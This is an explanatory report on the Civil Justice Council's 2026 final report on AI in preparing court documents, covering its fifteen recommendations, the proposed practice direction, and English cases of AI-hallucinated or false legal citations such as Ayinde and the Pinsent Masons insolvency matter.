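# The Civil Justice Council's 2026 final report on using AI to prepare court documents in England and Wales

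## What is the Civil Justice Council's report, and which documents does it cover?

On 29 October 2026 the Civil Justice Council (CJC), the statutory body that advises on the civil justice system of England and Wales, published *Use of AI for the Preparation of Court Documents: Final Report*. The CJC's working group concluded that lawyers should remain responsible for their court documents under their existing professional duties, and should not have to declare that AI helped with a claim or a written legal argument. But a witness of fact (someone who tells the court what they saw, heard or did) would have to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their statement. An expert witness would have to disclose any use of AI that generated or influenced the substance of their evidence.

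The report makes 15 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. Much of the scheme depends on the Civil Procedure Rule Committee (CPRC) agreeing to write a new practice direction on AI. Until it does, solicitors filing documents in the High Court work under the existing rules.

### Why the recommendations do not bind anyone

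The UK Parliament's *Civil Procedure Act 1997* established the CJC as an advisory body, which the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts, must maintain. Its members include judges, lawyers, civil servants from the courts' administration, people who know consumer affairs or the lay advice sector, and people who can represent particular kinds of litigant, such as businesses or employees. The council keeps the civil justice system under review and refers proposals for change to the Lord Chancellor and the CPRC, but it has no power to make rules itself.

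That power belongs to the CPRC, which makes the Civil Procedure Rules (CPR). These rules govern cases in the county court, the High Court and the civil division of the Court of Appeal. The committee consists of judges, barristers, solicitors and two members from the lay advice sector or consumer affairs. To make a new rule, it first consults whomever it considers appropriate, and at least eight members must sign the text. The Lord Chancellor may then allow the rule or disallow it, giving written reasons. If allowed, the rule goes into a statutory instrument, a form of secondary legislation that either House of Parliament can annul.

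A practice direction (PD) supplements the rules and tells parties how to comply with them, such as what a document must contain or what words the signer must use. It does not go through Parliament in the way a rule does, so it is easier to change when technology is moving quickly. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee (CPRC) revises both the rules and the practice directions, as its *CPRC annual report 2021* explains. The working group counted practice directions as procedural rules when it asked whether new rules were necessary, so the distinction mattered little for its purposes. The distinction still appears in Carolino (2026), *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*, which describes the recommendation on expert evidence as an amendment to the CPR themselves.

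Professional guidance, by contrast, comes from outside the courts. The Solicitors Regulation Authority regulates solicitors and the Bar Standards Board regulates barristers. Both have conduct rules that already forbid lawyers to mislead the court or advance a point that is not properly arguable. Guidance helps lawyers apply duties like these to new situations, such as using an AI research tool. But a regulator's guidance applies only to the people it regulates. A factory manager who gives evidence about a broken machine has no legal regulator. Many expert witnesses belong to a professional body, but their particular duties to the court come from the CPR. This partly explains why the working group could leave lawyers' written arguments largely to the regulators and still want new declarations from witnesses and experts.

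In practice, the advisers and the rule-makers overlap. The Master of the Rolls, the senior judge who heads civil justice, chairs both the CJC and the CPRC, according to the Civil Justice Council's *Members' biographies*. Sir Geoffrey Vos held that office when the final report came out. Legal Futures, in *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026), named Sir Colin Birss, who chaired the working group, as the incoming Master of the Rolls. If the present arrangement continues, Birss will chair the committee that decides what to do with the report. That makes adoption more likely, though not certain, since the committee has at least fourteen other members.

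### The working group and its brief

The CJC decided to set up the group at its annual strategy meeting in January 2025. The project's web page, the Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, lists eight members, none of whom represented expert witnesses. Birss was then Deputy Head of Civil Justice. His deputy chair was Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, a High Court judge. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) identifies her as interim deputy president of the court's business and property division. Four others came from the CJC's own membership: a solicitor, a barrister, a lay representative and a specialist in digital technology. Shobana Iyer represented the Bar Council, the professional body for barristers, and Lisa McClory represented the Law Society, its equivalent for solicitors.

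Under its original terms of reference, the working group was to consider whether rules are needed to govern the use of AI "by legal representatives" (solicitors, barristers and other regulated lawyers who act for a party) in preparing court documents. The terms covered expert reports only where lawyers helped prepare them, so an engineer who used a chatbot to draft her own conclusions would have fallen outside the inquiry. At the group's request, the CJC extended the terms to cover experts' own use of AI.

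The group published its interim report, the Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, on 17 February 2026 and invited responses. It changed some of its proposals before October. The interim report is still useful for its definitions, including that of a court document.

### The documents in one contract dispute

The working group defines a court document as one that somebody creates in order to provide it to the court. It sorted these documents into four categories: statements of case; skeleton arguments and other advocacy documents; witness statements; and expert reports. The categories differ in who writes the documents and who is responsible for their contents.

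A bakery in Leeds pays £150,000 for an industrial oven. The seller, a sole trader who imports them, promised in the contract that the oven would bake 400 loaves an hour, but it bakes about half that. The bakery loses a supermarket order and sues.

The bakery's lawyers start with the particulars of claim, which set out the contract, the promise about output, the breach and the money lost. The seller's lawyers answer with a defence. Both documents are statements of case, also known as pleadings. A legal representative usually signs a statement of case, which must also carry a statement of truth, in which the signer says they believe the facts in the document are true. The client may sign the statement of truth, so the bakery's director may vouch for facts worded by a solicitor or the solicitor's software.

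Before the hearing, the bakery's barrister writes a skeleton argument, which outlines the legal case she will make in court. She will argue that the figure of 400 loaves was a binding term and not mere sales talk, and cite earlier judgments in support. The document goes in under her name and is backed by her professional duty to the court, not by a statement of truth. The working group put chronologies, lists of issues and case summaries in the same category, whether or not the two sides have agreed the text.

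The bakery's production manager watched the oven's first full run, and her account goes into a witness statement. A solicitor usually interviews the witness and drafts the statement, but the evidence is the manager's, and she signs the statement of truth. Under PD 32, the practice direction on written evidence, the statement should be in her own words if practicable. In the Business and Property Courts, which hear specialist commercial disputes, a stricter practice direction, PD 57AC, applies to statements for trial, and a lawyer who helped prepare the statement must sign a certificate too.

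Lawyers sometimes give witness statements too. The bakery's solicitor might sign one early in the case to explain to the judge why she needs more time. That statement wouldn't be expected to preserve an onlooker's own words. In its first proposals, the working group treated statements for trial differently from other witness statements.

Nobody at the bakery can prove why the oven was slow, so the court will want to hear from an engineer. As an expert witness, the engineer may give an opinion within her field, such as that the burners were too small for the chamber. She writes and signs her own report. Her main duty is to the court, even if the bakery is paying her fee. PD 35, the practice direction on experts, sets out a special statement of truth for her to use.

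The seller's original quotation, the invoice and the oven's maintenance log are not court documents in this sense, because nobody wrote them for the court. They come into the case through disclosure, when each side tells the other which relevant documents it has. Lawyers already use AI to search large collections of such documents, and the working group also looked at that.

### Generative AI and hallucination

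The working group focused mainly on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or video in response to a user's instructions. Those that write text generally rely on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of writing which words are likely to follow which. Their output can therefore be fluent but wrong. The bakery's barrister might ask a chatbot for a Court of Appeal decision on sales talk and receive the names of two parties, a year, a correctly formatted case number and a persuasive paragraph of reasoning for a case that no court ever decided. False material that an AI system presents as real is called a hallucination. Hallucinations can also include invented statutes or journal articles, and made-up words in a quotation.

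A fictitious case is easy to detect because anyone can look it up. But the Civil Justice Council's interim report also raised the problem of errors and biases that a model learns from its training data, which a lawyer may pass on without noticing.

The group classed other uses as administrative, such as correcting spelling and grammar, transcription, formatting and accessibility software. These do not generate substantive content, meaning they don't change what a document says. For example, the solicitor's software does an administrative job when it types up a recording of the production manager's interview, but if it then turns "it seemed slow to me" into "output was well below the contractual rate", it has changed her evidence. The group found legal research software harder to classify because the results may end up in a skeleton argument, and in February its members disagreed about whether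 such software should concern them at all.

By October the test had become whether AI has "generated or influenced" a document's substantive content. The word "influenced" makes the test broad, because a person can write every word of a document and still take its substance from AI.

### What the group left out

The inquiry covered only civil justice, not criminal cases. Its largest omission within civil justice was litigants in person, who conduct their cases without a lawyer. Suppose the seller of the oven cannot afford a solicitor and writes his defence with a chatbot. His document serves the same purpose as one from a law firm and may contain the same invented authorities. But the working group based its approach on the fact that lawyers answer to a regulator and have professional duties a judge can rely on, and neither is true of him. The group was also reluctant to discourage a tool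 that could improve access to justice for people in his position.

It had some sympathy with the idea that such litigants might declare their use of AI, which would at least alert the judge to possible errors, but it reached no view and suggested that the CJC might want a separate report. Legal Futures reports that respondents to the consultation asked for guidance anyway, and the final report recommends that the CJC and the CPRC consider the question urgently.

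The inquiry also did not cover judges' own use of AI. The judiciary issued guidance on this in October 2025. In October 2026, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, under which AI may support the work of the courts but not replace a judge's decision.

The group also set aside the deliberate use of AI to deceive a court. If the seller generated a fake email in which the bakery accepted 200 loaves an hour, that would be forgery, and requiring a declaration about AI would do little to prevent it, because someone who forges an email can also sign a false declaration. The group still considered the danger real. It noted that AI can now produce realistic text, images and video and can manipulate metadata, the hidden record of when and how someone made a file. It cited *Crypto Open Patent Alliance v Wright*, a 2024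 High Court judgment, as an example of the trouble that forged evidence causes in the civil courts.

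## What had gone wrong when lawyers used AI in court documents?

Lawyers had filed documents that cited invented or irrelevant authorities (judgments, statutes or rules used to support a legal point), because nobody had looked them up. *AI and Court Documents*, a note by the law firm Wiggin, says the CJC's February consultation followed several prominent examples and a warning from the President of the King's Bench Division, one of the most senior judges in England and Wales. The CJC had already decided to set up its working group some months before that warning.

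The warning comes from Sharp and Johnson (2025), in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, a judgment of 6 June 2025. The judges dealt with two unrelated cases that colleagues had referred to them under the "Hamid" jurisdiction, the High Court's power to enforce lawyers' duties to the court.

### Ayinde: five cases that did not exist

Frederick Ayinde wanted the London Borough of Haringey to house him while it reviewed its decision that he was not in priority need. Haringey Law Centre, a charity, took on his case. A pupil barrister, who was still in training, wrote and signed the grounds for judicial review, the document arguing that the council had acted unlawfully.

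Her grounds cited five judgments that do not exist. In one, *El Gendi v Camden*, the High Court had supposedly held in 2020 that a council breaches its duty if it fails to provide accommodation during a review. Its neutral citation, the reference number that identifies a judgment, belonged to a case about a charity's business rates. The grounds also claimed that the Housing Act 1996 "requires" councils to provide this accommodation, but the Act says they "may".

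The council's solicitor searched for the cases and told the law centre on 4 February 2025 that he could not find them. Two weeks later he told it that they did not exist. The law centre's paralegal repeatedly asked the barrister for copies but never got any. On 5 March the law centre sent the council a reply that the barrister had drafted, having changed only "me" and "I" to "we". In it, the law centre referred to "cosmetic errors" and declined to explain them.

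The council applied for its wasted costs. At the hearing in April, the barrister said she had dragged the reference to *El Gendi* from a list of cases she kept. Ritchie (2025), in *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey*, rejected this because a case that does not exist could not have got onto a list of real ones. He found that she had put the five cases in without caring whether they existed, but he could not determine whether she had used AI. He ordered her and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each and required both to be referred to their regulators.

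The barrister changed parts of her account before the second hearing. She still denied using AI tools for research, but said she might have relied on the AI summaries that appear above internet search results without realising what they were. She could not produce her list because she had deleted it on the advice of a senior colleague. She also told the court about a County Court case in which her documents had cited non-existent judgments. She maintained that the legal principles were sound and that other authorities supported them. Her side compared the false citations to the wrong label on a tin that contains the right product, an argument that Sharp and Johnson thought missed the point entirely.

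The judges thought the barrister had either deliberately cited fake cases or used generative AI and untruthfully denied it. Either would be a contempt of court, but they decided against contempt proceedings because the facts would be hard to settle in a summary procedure, the people who had trained and supervised her might share the blame, and she was very junior and already faced an investigation. They warned that their leniency was not a precedent. They referred her to the Bar Standards Board, and referred the law centre's solicitor to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) because he had responded inadequately to the council's letters. They cleared the paralegal.

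Nobody established where the five cases came from, so the most widely cited English judgment on lawyers' misuse of AI is partly about a case in which AI use was never proved.

### Al-Haroun: a solicitor who relied on his client's research

Nobody disputed that AI was used in the other case. Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank and a related company over a financing agreement. In spring 2025 he asked the High Court to set aside an order that gave the defendants more time to file evidence. He and his solicitor each supported the request with a witness statement that cited legal authorities.

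Mrs Justice Dias, the judge dealing with the request, became suspicious of the citations. A judicial assistant listed 45 that the claimant's side had put before the court and found that 18 of the cases did not exist. Many of the others did not contain the words quoted from them or did not support the point they were cited for. One of the invented decisions was attributed to Dias herself. Sharp and Johnson took this as a sign that the solicitor had not planned to deceive her, since any such attempt was bound to fail.

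Al-Haroun said he had found the citations using public AI tools, legal search engines and other online sources, and had trusted them. His solicitor relied on this research without checking it. A barrister who saw the papers advised against making the application, but did not point out that the citations were fake. The court accepted that the solicitor did not know they were fake, so his conduct did not meet the test for contempt. It called his conduct a "lamentable failure" to make a basic check and referred him to the SRA.

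Al-Haroun was representing himself when the main dispute reached a hearing later that June (Foxton, 2025, *Hamad Al Haroun v Qatar National Bank QPSC & Anor*). The bank won. The judge commented on the claimant's "hallucinatory" references, according to *Qatar National Bank Beats £89M Claim Over Share Deal* (Dourou, 2025).

### The duties the court relied on

Sharp and Johnson relied on existing conduct rules to decide both cases and did not need a rule about AI. Those rules forbid lawyers from misleading the court or making points that are not properly arguable. A solicitor can break the rule against misleading the court by omission, and a barrister can break it by recklessness. Solicitors must also avoid wasting the court's time, tell it about relevant cases they know of, and provide a competent service. They remain accountable for work that other people do on their behalf.

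The judges concluded from these duties that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against an authoritative source before using them in professional work. Such sources include the government's database of legislation and the National Archives' public database of judgments. Lawyers who rely on somebody else's AI research must check it too, just as they would have to check research a trainee had done without AI.

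Regulators and professional bodies had been publishing warnings about AI since 2023, but the court concluded that guidance was not enough on its own. It expected managing partners of law firms and heads of barristers' chambers to take practical measures, and said that in future Hamid hearings it would ask whether they had. Law360's *Lawyers Can't Shift Blame For AI Errors, Law Society Warns* reports that the Law Society was still reminding solicitors in October 2026 that they are accountable when they use AI.

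### What a court can do to the lawyer

The mildest sanction is public criticism in a judgment. A court can also make a costs order, strike out a case, refer the lawyer to a regulator, start contempt proceedings or send the papers to the police. The CJC's proposed practice direction would restate these powers. The choice depends partly on how the false material came to be filed, how much time and money were spent dealing with it, and whether the lawyer gave a full and truthful explanation straight away. Sharp and Johnson said that public criticism alone would rarely be enough, and that a court would probably refer any lawyer who files false citations to the regulator.

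A wasted costs order makes a lawyer pay costs personally. The court must find that the lawyer acted improperly, unreasonably or negligently, that this caused a party unnecessary expense, and that an order would be just. It must first give the lawyer a chance to respond. Because negligence is enough, the local council could recover money from Ayinde's lawyers without proving that anyone had lied.

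Contempt is much harder to establish. The lawyer must have put false material before the court intending it to be treated as genuine, and must have known it was false or had no honest belief it was true. Carelessness is not enough, and contempt must be proved to the criminal standard. Even if the judge thinks the lawyer may have committed contempt, whether proceedings are worthwhile is a separate decision. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

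The most serious cases can amount to perverting the course of justice, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. One barrister went to prison for 12 months because he had arranged for another person to put a fake authority before a court, and he was disbarred in 2008, but his case did not involve AI.

In May 2025, a former solicitor named Bandla cited 25 non-existent cases in his appeal against being struck off. He denied using AI but admitted that he had not checked the cases. The judge struck out his grounds of appeal as an abuse of the court's process.

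### Did the sanctions get harsher?

In April 2026 a county court judge dealt with two solicitors over the appeal papers in a small claim about the return of goods. *Rodney v Gee'z Micro Bar & Pitstop* (Grimshaw, 2026) describes a skeleton argument with wrong citation numbers and irrelevant cases, and an unsigned list of legal propositions. One line of the list read "your client was a litigant in person", which looks like advice to a lawyer and makes no sense in a document addressed to a judge. The opposing barrister had spotted the bad citations.

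The solicitor in charge said that a paralegal had used electronic research tools, including the research assistant in the firm's case management software, and may have used AI. He had read the resulting notes but had not checked the cases. The judge accepted his explanation and his remorse, and found recklessness about accuracy but no deliberate attempt to mislead. He referred both solicitors to the SRA, had the judgment published, and considered contempt proceedings disproportionate.

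A month later the same problem surfaced at Pinsent Masons, a large commercial law firm. The firm had asked the High Court to transfer a set of insolvency cases from one practitioner to another and to release the outgoing practitioner from liability. The judge asked what power he had to order the release where the practitioner was a liquidator. In *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*, Mullen (2026) reconstructs what happened next from 59 pages of a junior solicitor's conversations with an AI tool the firm was piloting.

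The junior solicitor asked the tool what rule 12.37(5) of the insolvency rules said. The tool produced a paragraph that gave the court exactly the power it had asked about, but the real paragraph deals with who may apply. The tool's answers repeatedly included advice to check the wording on the government's legislation website, but the solicitor apparently never did. The firm sent the court a letter that quoted the invented text after the words "provides as follows". A senior associate and a partner had approved the letter without checking the rule or knowing that AI was involved.

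The judge looked up the rule and asked for an explanation. The junior solicitor used the tool again to help write one, and the firm's second letter claimed the text had been a "summary conclusion" drawn from several provisions. The judge could not accept this. He suggested that if the firm had told him the truth and apologised, he might have done no more than make sure its clients did not pay for the mistake. Instead, he publicly criticised the firm and the two senior lawyers and left the investigation to the SRA, to which the firm had already reported itself. He had serious concerns about the junior solicitor's honesty, but decided pursuing contempt would be disproportionate.

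In these two cases, both judges were about as lenient as Sharp and Johnson had been in *Ayinde* a year earlier, despite the warning that leniency in that case was no precedent. Neither made a wasted costs order, although Pinsent Masons agreed to cover its former clients' extra costs. The courts have also been mild with the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS). LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (2026) reported in July that CPS lawyers had cited two fake cases to the High Court. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reported that it cited another in the autumn, which the court called "unsatisfactory" but found had made no difference to the outcome.

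The most severe penalty came from the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal, which in September 2026 struck off a registered foreign lawyer, someone who had qualified abroad, after he used misleading AI-generated quotations and citations while defending himself before it (Rose, 2026, *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT*). The tribunal pointed to his repeated failure to verify his submissions (Dino, 2026, *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations*). Courts usually refer these cases to the regulators, so a lawyer whom a judge treats leniently may still lose their career long after the judgment.

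### Why a real case can be harder to catch

Someone with no legal knowledge can identify an invented citation in a minute by typing its number into the National Archives' database. Either nothing comes up or, as with *El Gendi*, a different case does.

Suppose instead that the barrister for the bakery with the slow oven cites a real Court of Appeal judgment, with the correct party names, year and number. She relies on an AI tool's claim that the judgment makes any seller's promise about output a binding term. But the court based its decision on the seller being an expert and the buyer not being one, and did not address promises in general. Software that only checks whether citations exist will not find this mistake. Somebody has to read the judgment and work out what it decided. Lawyers can disagree honestly about that, so the mistake may look like an ambitious argument.

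In *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*, Lee says that an authority must exist and must say what the lawyer claims it says. All the authorities in the small claim seem to have existed, though some were cited with the wrong numbers and none was relevant to the point. Grimshaw gave their existence as one of his reasons for not going further. That is fair when judging the lawyers' fault, but an irrelevant real case can mislead a judge for longer than a fake one.

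The best protection is a good opponent, who has the motive and expertise to read the cases. But Mullen noted that applications like Pinsent Masons' are uncontested, which leaves the court particularly exposed. He caught the false rule because he knew that part of the insolvency rules and was surprised to hear of a power he had never seen there.

### How many cases there have been

Matthew Lee, a barrister who collects cases of false citations, has the fullest count for the United Kingdom. He knew of two or three cases in February 2025. His count was 76 on 3 September 2026 (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and reached 100 on 28 October, the day before the CJC's final report (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

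Only about 18 of the 100 entries involve lawyers or law firm teams. Another 64 involve people without a lawyer, a group in which Lee includes lawyers representing themselves, and the rest are mixed or unclear. Most of the entries come from tribunals. The High Court, the County Court and the Court of Appeal together account for 23, so the CPR would apply to less than a quarter of the entries.

Lee includes suspected and disputed cases, so an entry does not prove that anybody used AI. He also counts entries rather than judgments, and two entries may concern the same judgment. Both choices could make his total too high. But the collection misses false citations that nobody notices, and real cases cited for the wrong point are especially likely to go unnoticed.

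The Bureau of Investigative Journalism made a separate count from published judgments and shared it with the Guardian. It found at least 25 court cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one case, a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on an invented ruling. The count cannot be compared directly with Lee's because it also includes problems other than false citations, such as a police officer's use of Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement in a criminal case.

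The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a worldwide database of court decisions about AI-hallucinated material. It had 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 in December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to the legal technology company Vaquill. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database does not track all fake citations, some of which were not produced by AI.

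### How often AI tools get the law wrong

These counts cannot give an error rate, because nobody records how many times lawyers used AI and got the law right. If the tools make errors half as often but lawyers use them ten times as much, the number of incidents will still rise.

Few studies have measured how often legal AI tools hallucinate, and their figures are old. In June 2026, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still relied on a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that specialist legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. These tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a collection of legal documents and gives what it finds to a language model to write an answer. This should make invented cases less likely, but the model can still misread a real one. AI has improved so much since those tests that the figures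 are a poor guide to the tools lawyers use now.

The Pinsent Masons transcripts are more recent, though they show only one tool used on one question in March and April 2026. The tool got the content of several insolvency provisions wrong, including the rule under which the firm had applied. When the junior solicitor finally pasted in the full text of that rule, the tool correctly answered that the quoted wording was not in it. In this instance, the tool was much more reliable when it was given the source text.

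Pinsent Masons' AI tool produced unprompted warnings of uncertainty, but they did not prevent the error. The solicitor sent the letter to the court within ten minutes of the last warning. A tax tribunal had suggested in 2025 that people could reduce the danger by telling an AI tool not to answer if it was unsure. Sharp and Johnson doubted that this would help much and considered checking the output against an authoritative source to be the essential safeguard.

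## What do the fifteen recommendations say, and what would the new practice direction do?

The working group proposed the two declarations for witnesses of fact and experts, and asked the CPRC to gather the existing law on AI into one practice direction. It also assigned further work to the regulators and the CJC, and rejected several stricter controls.

Carolino, Legal Futures and Local Government Lawyer describe the recommendations in much the same way. The table groups them by subject rather than by the CJC's numbering, so one row may cover several recommendations or only part of one.

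| What the working group concluded | Who must act | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers and their regulators remain the starting point for controlling AI in court documents | Regulators and lawyers | Restates the present position |
| Regulators should explore joint guidance and make sure that professional training covers responsible AI use | Regulators | New work for regulators, but no new duty to the court |
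| A new practice direction should take a functional, risk-based approach to AI | CPRC | Creates a new text |
| It should consolidate the law on accuracy, verification and responsibility | CPRC | Restates duties |
| It should give guidance on the existing sanctions for misuse | CPRC | Restates powers |
| It should give guidance on particular tasks, such as preparing witness statements and possibly disclosure | CPRC | Adds guidance |
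| A witness of fact should declare that AI did not generate or influence the substance of their statement | CPRC | Adds a duty |
| An expert should declare any AI use that generated or influenced the substance of their evidence, and the guidance for experts should change | CPRC | Adds a duty |
| Lawyers should not have to declare AI use in statements of case, skeleton arguments or other advocacy documents | Nobody | Rejects a duty |
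| Witness statements that lawyers prepare and sign themselves need no new rule, unless the lawyer is a witness of fact | Nobody | Rejects a duty |
| Lawyers should not generally have to name the AI tools they used | Nobody | Rejects a duty |
| Parties should not have to ask the court's permission to use AI | Nobody | Rejects a duty |
| The CJC should urgently consider litigants in person, and the CPRC should then revise the practice direction as needed | CJC, then CPRC | Postpones the question |

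The CPRC still needs to know which duties were rejected so that it can leave them out of the new practice direction. The working group rejected a general requirement for lawyers to name their AI tools, but a judge who has a reason to ask about them can still do so. The recommendations would not have prevented what happened in the Pinsent Masons case, where the judge asked the firm to explain its invented rule and eventually received a transcript of the solicitor's conversations with the AI tool.

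A permission requirement would have been much more burdensome. The bakery's solicitor would have had to apply to the court before using AI to draft a chronology of the oven dispute. The seller's solicitor could have objected, and a judge would have spent time on the choice of software before drafting began.

The working group asks regulators only to "explore the possibility" of joint guidance, so a regulator could decide against it and still have followed the recommendation.

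### A test based on the job and the risk

Under a functional approach, the rules depend on what someone used AI to do, whichever product they used. Under a risk-based approach, the rules get stricter as the possible harm to the case increases. According to Local Government Lawyer, the rules would focus on whether AI generated or influenced the substance of a document, and on the risk this posed to the integrity of the proceedings.

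A list of permitted and forbidden products would soon be out of date, although it would be simpler. A judge would learn very little from a product's name, because the same word processor can now correct a comma, condense a hundred emails and write a paragraph of legal argument.

National Law Review (2026) points out that PD 57AD, which governs disclosure in the Business and Property Courts, already requires lawyers to use technology without specifying which. The article quotes the Victorian engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel, who feared that rules on the use of iron in railways would "embarrass and shackle the progress of improvement". The Civil Justice Council had a similar concern in its interim report. It wanted the courts to get the most out of new technology, to reduce costs and widen access to justice, without losing public confidence in the rule of law.

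The disadvantage of a functional test is that somebody has to find out what the AI did, and often only the person who used it knows. The test can also produce different results for uses that look alike.

The bakery's production manager types her own account of the oven's first run, and her software corrects "recieved". This doesn't change her evidence, and the working group had already classed spelling correction as administrative in February. But the same software might also offer to improve her style by changing "I think the burners kept going out" to "The burners kept going out". If she accepts, her statement no longer shows her doubt, which the seller's barrister would have wanted to ask her about. AI has then influenced the substance of her evidence, though she may think of the change as a grammar check.

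Summarising a file is harder to classify because the risk depends on how the summary is used. The bakery's solicitor asks an AI tool to summarise 600 pages of emails and maintenance records in two pages. If she uses the summary only to decide what to read first, the risk to the court is small. If she turns it into a chronology for the judge, a wrong date could end up in a court document. She would not have to declare the AI use, but she would be responsible for the date. If she shows the summary to the production manager before interviewing her, the manager may start to "remember" things she only read there, and may no longer be able to sign her declaration. If the engineer relies on the summary for her opinion about the burners, she would probably have to disclose it.

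Summaries can also leave out important evidence, which a check of citations will not reveal. The solicitor can confirm every email the summary mentions and still miss the one it left out, in which the seller admitted that the oven was slow. To find that email, she has to read the file, which takes up most of the time the tool could save.

The proposed rules on using AI to draft evidence depend on whose evidence it is. If an AI tool writes the production manager's statement from a few notes, she cannot truthfully sign the proposed declaration, even if she reads the draft and agrees with every sentence. If it drafts the engineer's report, the engineer may use the draft but must disclose enough about the AI's role for the other side to test her opinion. If it drafts the solicitor's own statement explaining why she needs more time, she doesn't have to make a declaration about AI, but she still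 signs a statement of truth and can face sanctions if the contents are false.

It is unclear how small an effect would count as having "influenced" a statement. A witness who asks a chatbot what a burner is before writing her statement has arguably let AI influence it. The CPRC should probably clarify this with examples in the practice direction, because most witnesses will sign such a declaration only once and will have no experience to guide them.

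### What the practice direction would contain

Solicitors currently have to look in several places to find the law on AI in court documents. The duty to check AI research is in the *Ayinde* judgment, the requirements for witness statements and expert reports are in three practice directions, and the law on wasted costs and contempt is elsewhere.

The new practice direction would set out in one place the court's approach to accuracy, verification and responsibility. It would also explain the existing sanctions a lawyer may face, without adding new ones. The working group also wanted guidance on particular tasks. Whether this includes disclosure depends on another working group, which is considering changes to PD 57AD.

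Northern Ireland has already produced a practice direction on AI in civil proceedings, which its most senior judge, Dame Siobhan Keegan, signed on 23 November 2026. Irish Legal News' *NI* explains that whoever signs, files, verifies, adopts or relies on material is responsible for it, whether or not they used AI, and must check any material that AI helped to produce before relying on it. A court can order a party, lawyer, witness or expert to disclose whether and how far they used AI, and whether anyone verified the result. If someone breaks the rules, the court may reject a document, exclude evidence, make a costs order or refer a lawyer to a regulator.

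*Where the burden falls, Northern Ireland's new AI Practice Direction* (Keers, 1 December), a barrister's commentary, describes a division of duties that looks much like the CJC's. People who prepare pleadings and submissions have to verify them, while the new declarations are for witnesses and experts.

A practice direction can go further than the general duty behind it. Under the Northern Irish one, for example, checking AI output with another AI system is not sufficient. In *Ayinde*, the English court required lawyers to check AI research against an authoritative source, but left open whether software may do the comparing. The AI tool at Pinsent Masons made this comparison correctly once it had the full text of the real insolvency rule. A lawyer in Belfast who relied on such an answer alone would break the new practice direction, even if the answer was right.

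The CPRC will have to decide whether to include a similar ban on checking by AI. A ban is easy to understand, and it stops lawyers from using one unreliable tool to check the output of another. But software is getting better at comparing a quotation with its source, and may do it better than a tired solicitor. A requirement to check against the original text, with a named person responsible for the result, would stay sensible for longer.

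### Is it worth restating duties that lawyers already have?

Every lawyer who put a false citation before the court in *Ayinde* and the later cases already had a duty to check it, and years of published guidance to follow. The solicitor at Pinsent Masons did not act on his AI tool's warnings, so a paragraph in a practice direction probably would not have stopped him. Many respondents to the consultation thought the existing duties were enough. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the CJC's update of 30 June 2026 found a strong consensus on this for pleadings, skeleton arguments and other advocacy documents.

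Restating the law can also make it less clear. If the practice direction words the duty to verify slightly differently from the *Ayinde* judgment, lawyers will argue about the difference at their clients' expense. The CPR are already long, and Briggs (2026) noted in a speech that people have long debated whether the rules simplified civil procedure.

The best counterargument comes from *Ayinde*, where the court concluded that guidance alone was not enough. A practice direction has more force. Under the CPR, a court may strike out a statement of case when a party fails to comply with a practice direction, and a lawyer who ignored a plain instruction to check citations would struggle to deny negligence if the other side sought wasted costs.

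The practice direction would also be easier to find than a judgment. According to *The use of AI in preparing court documents*, a briefing by the law firm HFW, tools that draft pleadings and propose legal arguments are now available to lawyers at every level. Some of those lawyers will never read a long judgment about two cases unrelated to their own.

A clear practice direction would also help the opposing party. The local council's solicitor in *Ayinde* could have cited the paragraph requiring the law centre to verify its authorities and asked who had done so. The law centre might still have refused to answer, but it would have found it harder to dismiss the problem as "cosmetic errors".

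So the practice direction would probably do more to speed up responses to false citations than to prevent them. This benefit would be limited at first, because the working group left people without a lawyer for later, and Lee's collection of cases suggests that these people account for most false citations.

For evidence, however, the declarations would fill a gap in the current rules. Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses’ use of AI* (2026) reports that the working group, while considering the responses, asked whether statements of truth, disclosure obligations and cross-examination were sufficient. A witness can honestly sign a statement of truth for an account that a chatbot has improved, and no existing form requires her to mention the chatbot.

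### From recommendation to law

Keers noted that the recommendations were with the CPRC by 1 December 2026. No draft or timetable seems to have been public by then. The committee can accept the proposals, change them or decline to act.

If the committee accepts the recommendations, it must first draft a text, a job it often gives to a subcommittee. It may then consult, though it has more choice about this for a practice direction than for a rule. The working group already held a consultation, which closed on 14 April according to Hill Dickinson's *CJC consultation on AI in litigation* (2026). The committee might therefore skip another one, but respondents were commenting on the February proposals, not on the wording that witnesses would sign. A short consultation on the draft declarations would be worth the delay, since much depends on what "influenced" means.

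The Master of the Rolls normally makes practice directions under the CPR, with the approval of the Lord Chancellor or another justice minister. An amendment to the CPR themselves would also need a statutory instrument. The committee may be able to avoid needing one by putting the experts' declaration in PD 35, which already contains their statement of truth.

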